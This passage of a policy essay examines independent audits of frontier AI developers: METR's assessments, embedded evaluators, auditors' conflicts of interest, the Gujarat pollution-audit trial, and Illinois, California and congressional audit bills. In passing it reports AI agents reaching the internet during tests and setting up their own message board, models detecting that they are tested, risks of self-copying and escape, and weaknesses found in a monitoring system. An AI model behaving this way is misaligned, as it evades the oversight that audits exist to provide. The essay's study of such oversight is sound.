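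METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research, and was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably sound but depended partly on the company's own numbers. Readers could judge this because METR published all three estimates and its reasoning. If METR had reported only that the model passed, it would have left out its most important finding.

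### How long a finding stays valid

A finding can also go out of date. OpenAI resumed testing under new restrictions on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet the next day, by which time an auditor who had approved those restrictions would have been wrong.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each aspect of a company about as often as it changes. An auditor might review safety culture and decision-making once or twice a year, and examine a training run, release or serious incident when it happens. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing things, such as filter settings. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the tools the model can use, and would lapse automatically if any of them changed.

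METR did something like this in late 2025. It had already found that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, including AI that copies itself and escapes control. It extended that finding to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after judging that there had been no risky change in what the model could access, how OpenAI had built it or what its training rewarded. This approach means an auditor needn't start again with every release. By the same reasoning, a new architecture like Astra's would call for a fresh assessment.

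How large a change to a system should trigger a new review is unsettled. Developers update their systems constantly, and reviewing every adjusted filter would leave auditors no time for other work. Accountants have rough rules for how large an error matters, but Brundage and colleagues say that AI has no agreed equivalent. A judgement can also become outdated while a company's practices stay the same. AISI had decided with earlier models that it was acceptable to give agents internet access during tests, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

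### Whether audits are premature

A sceptic could conclude that the United States should not require audits yet. If a leading evaluator can't measure a model's ability to within a factor of 20, and models can detect when they are being tested, an auditor who certified a model as safe would be claiming more than anyone knows. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers can't yet properly evaluate even the simplest kind of AI, and that tests of many agents together are "a mess". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system might even "do more to protect AI companies than people".

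This is a good argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against auditing controls, records and decisions. An auditor doesn't need to predict what a model will do next to find out whether a test environment had a route to the internet, whether somebody investigated an alarm or who let a run continue. Logs of past events also don't change when they are audited, although someone has to protect them from tampering. Software can often search all of them, not just a few hundred samples.

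Other assessors already separate the two jobs. In October, the British Standards Institution launched one scheme that tests how well an application built on a language model performs, and another that assesses how a developer identifies and controls a product's risks, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The second scheme shows that an assessor can examine a company's precautions without first being able to predict how its model will behave. Both are commercial schemes for AI products in general, and they are not evidence that such audits would prevent an incident at a frontier developer.

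The reply to the sceptic has limits too. As with the 30-minute alert rule, an auditor can't judge whether a control is adequate without some idea of what the model can do. A monitor that reads reasoning traces is also a control, and it becomes less reliable as the traces become harder to follow. Small samples mislead auditors of controls as well. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 staged examples might catch anywhere from about 68% to 99% of such cases.

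The sceptic's objection therefore applies most strongly to AAL-1, because audits at that level consist largely of model tests and company statements. AAL-1 is also the only level that auditors have much experience with. The records and interviews that would address the objection mainly become available at AAL-2. If a law required only AAL-1, companies would pay mostly for the least dependable kind of evidence. California may be among the first to have to choose a level. Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

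## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who checks them

Few organisations are candidates to carry out the audits a state or Congress might ask for. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of their experience is in testing models, which is only part of an audit.

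### The nonprofits

METR is the best known of these organisations and is now fairly well funded. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it reported, in an announcement listed in its *Updates*, commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, about seven times what CAISI gets in a year. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and according to its *Why donate?* it cannot accept gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

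But METR also needs access to unreleased models, which only their developers can provide. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations since 2023, 19 of them done in partnership with a company. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can do without developers' money, but it would lose most of this work if the American developers refused it access. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that its access to non-public models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

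Contracts with developers have also limited what METR may publish. Non-disclosure agreements covered its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, and as late as June 2026 OpenAI could block METR from publishing conclusions that relied on non-public information. In May, METR (2026) showed readers Anthropic's influence on its review of part of an Anthropic risk report by publishing two versions, one written before it learned of changes Anthropic planned to make and one written after. An appendix explained the differences.

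Redwood Research and Transluce are nonprofits too. Redwood studies how to stay in control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, and its staff often work alongside METR's. The Redwood researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack was working as a contractor for METR. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Transluce develops ways to examine what AI models do and why. Apollo Research specialises in studying models that deceive the people testing them.

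Redwood and Apollo have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These grants are a much weaker tie to Anthropic than a fee from the company would be, but a critic could reasonably want to know about them.

Kahn reported that AVERI, the think tank that promotes audits, had raised $7.5 million by January, partly from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. METR would refuse such money. Contributors to AVERI's January paper include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could get work if governments adopted its proposals. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and it would be hard to write them without such people.

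### Firms that sell assessments

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the safety nonprofits too close to the leading companies. Alternatives include businesses such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes.

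Clients of commercial assessors normally choose the firm, pay its fee and decide who may read the report. Irregular, the security contractor involved in the incidents at Meta and Google, works for developers on a commercial basis. Accountants are also entering the market. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has launched a joint service with the AI Underwriting Company that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

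Desai, whose own firm sells assessments, writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms understand internal controls, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover the gaps. This would add expertise, but each organisation would bring its own commercial ties.

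### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 18 September, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply some. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISSI's budget.

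Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two would jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design new services for businesses. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to get more companies using Claude, and had just announced a similar partnership with OpenAI. Accenture's consultants could therefore lose business if its evaluators wrote a damning report. NPR noted that neither company's press release about the evaluations addressed this.

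According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will offer the same service to other developers, so the conflict could spread. But with several such clients, Accenture would depend less on any one of them, and it can hire on a scale that no nonprofit in the field can match.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes them as saying that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds. On a plain reading, Accenture fails the condition on other commercial business. METR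 seems to meet all three conditions, although free access to models would count as a reward if companies withdrew it after a bad report.

METR works with Anthropic on different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval and that METR uses its own money. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

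The team can't normally see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for a model with a new architecture like Astra's. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but it decides when they do. METR also prevents its researchers on other Anthropic projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

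Anthropic grants evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest, they investigate particular questions with whatever access the company allows and publish only with its consent. SecureBio works at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish freely, apart from redactions. Only METR has the highest level, which adds access close to an employee's.

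Newer partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they are competent and can keep secrets. This is sensible, as even METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. But Anthropic decides who gets more access, so an evaluator that wants it has a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

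Six people also can't read everything. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, called six evaluators a pilot and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He works in an industry that sells security checks, but he is probably right that the team will spend much of its time just keeping up. The first results will show whether it can choose well what to read. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November.

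Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has a small stake in Goodfire, one of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme. This shows how hard it is to find an outsider with no ties. In June, OpenAI had the right to block assessors' conclusions. Its assessors will have the freedom METR has at Anthropic only if their contracts drop that right.

### The complaints about METR

In September, as the companies looked for evaluators, Curi reported that critics had singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its supporters consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The critics also objected to evaluators' ties to the companies they would police. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work for METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face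 attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

The two complaints concern opposite biases, because an auditor who fears AI might exaggerate its dangers and one with friends at a developer might go easy on that developer. David Sacks combines them by arguing that METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, which has its own links to the AI safety movement. If he is right, METR would tend to be lenient towards Anthropic and tough on its competitors. Nobody has shown such a bias in METR's findings, but Anthropic gives METR more access than it gives any other evaluator, so readers will have to rely more on METR's judgement when it evaluates Anthropic.

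METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator's spouse was not yet on the board of OpenAI's foundation during the investigation. What METR should do the next time OpenAI has an incident is still an open question. An accounting firm would normally keep an auditor whose spouse held such a seat off the job.

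METR had already disclosed more potential conflicts of interest than its critics found. According to NPR, it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from some AI companies, and people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

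AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judging what models can do. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. This is a good reason to let a former Anthropic employee work as an evaluator, but a much weaker reason to let that person evaluate Anthropic in the first year, when five or six other developers need checking.

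Others want evaluators from outside the existing auditing community. Anka Reuel of Stanford suggests that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could do some of the evaluations. Musk proposed that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. The reviewers would have plenty of expertise, but each company would have to show its best work to a rival. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

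### How the client's choice bends a result

A client's influence can weaken an audit even if nobody takes a bribe or lies. A firm that wants next year's contract may agree to exclude the contractor's test environment from the audit, accept an explanation it would otherwise have checked, or describe a "failure" as an "area for improvement". Each decision is defensible on its own. A client can also reward leniency with a consulting contract, better access or a job.

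Letting a company choose its auditor distorts results even if every auditor ignores such rewards. Suppose five competent firms would each rate a company's safety, with honest errors that are independent, normally distributed and centred on the truth. If the company can predict which firm will give the most favourable rating and hires it, the rating will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too favourable, which is the expected value of the highest of five draws from a standard normal distribution. With two firms to choose from, the bias is still nearly 0.6 standard deviations. If someone else assigns the firm at random, the average bias is zero, although any single rating may still be wrong.

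In practice, companies can't predict an auditor's opinion perfectly, but they can ask around, and an auditor's past reports are a good guide. Paying auditors centrally wouldn't solve this problem on its own, because a company could still choose the most lenient auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has made many polluting plants commission yearly audits of their emissions, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

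Over two years, the economists compared 473 plants, about half of which they had randomly picked for new rules. Under these rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, in what the economists call back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the second team's.

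Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the researchers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better people.

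For American lawmakers, the most worrying result is that Gujarat's audit requirement mostly produced false reports under the old system. A federal mandate that let each AI developer choose and pay its auditor could similarly produce many unreliable reports.

The trial doesn't show which change did the most good, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Auditing was also easier in Gujarat than it would be for frontier AI. An auditor there had to measure a known pollutant against a legal limit, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's monitoring is good enough. Gujarat also had a choice of auditors to assign to its hundreds of plants, while only a few organisations could audit a frontier developer. And the plants had reason to care about bad reports because the regulator could shut them down.

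Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a few of the first auditor's tests, would probably transfer best to AI audits. The second team could, for example, try to reach the internet from the same test environment or stage misbehaviour for the monitor to catch. It would need access too, so companies would have to admit more outsiders. It also couldn't repeat an interview exactly, since staff would know what to expect.

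### Accountants before and after Enron

Since the 1930s, federal law has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to have their accounts audited, but the accounting profession largely supervised itself until 2002. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year after it was convicted of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

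Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. The firm could have afforded to lose the client, but the partners who handled Enron had much more at stake. Similarly, Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, but its size doesn't guarantee independence if the people running the Anthropic evaluation expect to be judged by how well the partnership goes.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made an independent committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The partner leading an audit must hand over to another partner after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,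 which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, and problems have continued. In its 2023 inspections, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits it examined. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. No one produces a comparable figure for AI evaluators.

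Like the 2002 act, the White House accord includes a board committee, but it has no equivalent of the oversight board and lets each company choose its auditor. Without waiting for Congress, its signatories could copy the act's ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit.

The comparison with accounting fails in other ways. Accountants can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance, but the developer holds most of the evidence about a training run. Accountants also follow detailed rules that took decades to write. And shareholders who lose money through false accounts can vote out directors or sue, whereas the victim of an AI hack may never have dealt with the developer.

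### What each remedy would fix

Most proposals address one kind of conflict of interest and leave others in place, as the table shows. Under "pooled funding", developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors.

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | What remains | Need for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ties that readers don't know about | The ties themselves | None, though a law could punish omissions |
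| Cooling-off periods | Leniency in the hope of a job; loyalty to a recent employer | Friendships and a shared outlook | None if contracts include them; a law would cover everyone |
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing a client's fee | The company's choice of auditor and control of access | Helpful, because companies could leave a voluntary fund |
| Assigned auditors | Shopping for a kind auditor | Bias in whoever assigns them; control of access | Some power to make companies accept the auditor |
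| Accreditation | Unqualified or sham auditors | Pressure on qualified ones | A private body could do it, but needs oversight |
| Liability | The belief that a careless audit costs the auditor nothing | Pressure that stops short of negligence | Courts, and probably legislation |

Disclosure is the easiest option and has already begun. Several evaluators use AEF-1, a voluntary standard that requires them to answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public learned from these answers that OpenAI had given SecureBio less time than agreed. But readers still have to guess how much a disclosed tie, such as an evaluator sharing a building with a developer, affected the result.

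Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for auditors who join developers and for developers' staff who become auditors. Barring former developer staff from working for any auditor for a year would keep scarce experts out of the field. A narrower rule, under which a former Anthropic employee could immediately assess OpenAI but not Anthropic, would exclude fewer of them, though the employee might still be harder on a former rival.

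Companies could pool their money soon. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Its share of the planned investment, at least $200 million a year, would pay for many audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. If Anthropic paid that money into a fund run by outsiders, Accenture would have less reason to please it, though the two companies' other business together would still be a problem.

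Auditors' liability needs limits. If courts could make an auditor pay for all the damage a model caused, a firm that charged $1 million for an audit could face a claim for billions, and few would take the work. But with no liability at all, careless auditors would charge less than careful ones and take their business. A compromise would be to hold auditors liable for negligence up to a cap, or to let a regulator fine and suspend them. Either approach could still encourage auditors to write reports too vague to be proved wrong.

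The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. Like the Gujarat trial, this would address both how auditors are paid and who chooses them. The clearinghouse would also help new auditors enter the market, which would make assignment work better by giving it more qualified firms to choose from.

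The fees would be opt-in, however, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor might leave. To encourage developers to join Garcia and Siegel Singh's scheme, the government could buy only from those that take part, but that would have little effect on a company that doesn't need federal contracts. To bind every frontier developer, Congress would have to make participation compulsory. It would also have to give auditors a right to the records they need, because otherwise a company could accept the auditor and then withhold the evidence.

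A federal clearinghouse could also fall under political control. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They conclude that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors, since agencies can no longer be relied on to provide neutral technical judgement directly. But an administration that wanted to punish a developer could pressure whoever assigns the auditors. Random assignment from a published list would make such interference easier to spot. A state register of auditors, such as California's, would be harder for the president to influence, although a register alone doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

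## State audit laws and the bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Illinois was the only state that required frontier developers to undergo independent audits, and the first audits were more than a year away. Congress had passed no such requirement. The leading House bill would require closer scrutiny than Illinois does, but the version introduced in July would stop Illinois from enforcing its own law.

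### The Illinois law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its audit rule covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

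According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law as written covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, even if the developer has no office in the state. That includes practically every major developer in the world, though collecting a fine from a Chinese one would be difficult. Only a handful of models passed the computing threshold in 2026, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so whether a developer needs an audit will increasingly depend on the revenue test.

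According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois act requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act's framework requirements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The framework is a published document on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its systems and governs itself. It must also address risks from models the company uses internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Covering internal use goes further than the June executive order, whose review period depends on a planned release.

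The act lists the topics for a company's framework, but lets the company write its own rules on them. An auditor could therefore report a company that ignored its framework, but would have less to report if the company followed a weak one.

Before the final vote, Illinois lawmakers amended the audit provisions to clarify who is qualified to audit, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor must meet independence criteria, including limits on financial ties. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting factories did in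 Gujarat.

The developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions and send copies to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) adds that the developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. A company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than an AAL-2 audit would have cost at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, though it would probably worry more about the bad publicity.

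The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff concerns, send monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A good auditor would ask for those summaries early, because they show what worried employees before the audit began.

### California, New York and Utah

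California's SB 53 was the model for much of the Illinois act. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither requires an audit. SB 53 legally requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the state has to learn of violations from the company, an employee or a victim.

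On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Its report mentions no requirement for developers to commission an assessment. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington "is unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

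The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier, more ambitious draft of SB 813 that would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards. The lower set would have covered what the law already required, and the higher set would have recognised systems that went substantially beyond it. The final text runs to fewer than 1,700 words, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so it probably leaves much of the technical detail to be settled later.

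CalMatters reports that the state has until 1 January 2029 to open the register. That is a year after Illinois starts requiring audits, so developers may have to pick their first Illinois auditors without the register.

The Republican White House helped to stop a milder bill in Utah, HB 286, sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were foreseeably accessible to children would also have needed a child protection plan. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent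 but died in the state senate.

Accounts of HB 286 list no audit requirement, so in February the administration was objecting to little more than disclosure. Its position has moved since then, following Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the summer's break-ins. Fiefia, who unseated a state senator in June, plans to reintroduce his bill next session, and the administration's response will show how far its position has moved.

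### The June draft in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year by verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department's testing unit. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the testing unit from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

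The freeze would not have affected state laws on how people use AI, or general laws on privacy and civil rights. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the freeze could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said instead that the bill would "federalize" those laws.

Two software trade groups supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and several consumer groups criticized the freeze. The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that its preemption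 of state law would make it do more harm than good as written.

Saxena reports that the sponsors split up the draft because a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

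The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for two kinds of check. The first, which resembles the Illinois audit, would require "large" developers to hire an outside auditor every year to say whether they had "substantially complied" with their own frameworks. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

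The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. The company could make the auditor read documents on its premises or restrict note-taking. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

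The biggest companies, those above the higher thresholds in the table below, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. As in the June draft, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, and would also assess models the company uses only internally.

The bill sets an odd standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Under a literal reading, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits could pass even if it were certain to cause a $2 billion disaster. Regulations might set a stricter minimum for assessments, but the bill leaves a private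 firm to do a cost-benefit analysis that economists would find difficult.

The reporting rules are better designed. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not tone it down first. If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the verifier would have seven days to say so. The department could also order an extra assessment after an incident.

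The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that was enough. These provisions don't expressly require the company to follow the recommendations, although regulations could specify when it must. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. A serious but less urgent weakness could therefore lead to neither a mandatory fix nor a suspension, and most of what an auditor finds will probably be of that kind.

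The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The risk of losing their licence would discipline verifiers more than the risk of being sued. The department would have to revoke a firm's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the firm had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to document problems, and might lead them to list every conceivable fault. It would partly offset their incentive to be lenient towards the companies that choose them.

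The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. The continuing assessments would start only a year after the first licence went to a firm that could take on a client, so an administration that disliked them could delay them indefinitely. The annual audits would not require a licensed firm and would begin a year after the bill became law. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but could not lower them, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

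The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model. It does not define loss of control, so OpenAI's staff would still have had to decide on 27 June whether the term applied to agents that had set up their own message board.

### The measures compared

A dash in the table means that the measure sets no audit duty to which the heading could apply.

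| Measure | Threshold | Auditor | Frequency | Access | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year in revenue | Independent third party, hired by the developer | Yearly from 2028 | Access required, with protection for secrets | Redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | — | Verification organisations; a register of auditors by 2029 | — | — | — | — |
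| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (law) | Broadly as in Illinois | None required | — | — | Safety framework and reports on models | Fines, but none for lack of an audit |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties from $500 million a year | None required | — | — | Safety plan | Whistleblowers could have sued |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year | Licensed verifier | Twice a year | Developers would open up their models | Reports to the Commerce Department unit | Penalties |
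| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Over 10²⁶ operations; $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Independent third party, hired by the developer | Yearly | Records, staff and systems reasonably needed | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Over 10²⁶ operations; $5 billion and $10 billion over three years | Licensed verifier, hired by the developer | Report at least every six months | The same, without redactions | The same; the department also gets the report directly | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

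The federal fines would be much harder to ignore than those in Illinois, because a company that went without a verifier for a month could owe $30 million. By comparison, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate the models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### How a federal law could void state audits

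Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid states to legislate on a subject, as Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would. Under that section, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk.

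If Illinois sued a developer in 2028 for failing to hire an auditor, the developer would ask the court to dismiss the case under Section 9(b). Illinois might reply that an obligation dating from 2026 isn't "new", but the ban on enforcing such laws makes that argument difficult. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also names the Illinois act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the clause's targets. Unlike the freeze in the June draft, Section 9(b) has no expiry date.

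The July text would preempt state audit requirements before the federal ones took effect. If Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, Illinois couldn't enforce the audits due from January 2028, and no developer would owe a federal audit until the summer of 2028. The licensed assessments might come much later.

The federal bill would also cover different companies. A developer that earned $600 million last year but spent only $700 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the FRONTIER Act. If the federal bill preempted the Illinois law, that developer would not need an audit. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would need an audit only under the FRONTIER Act.

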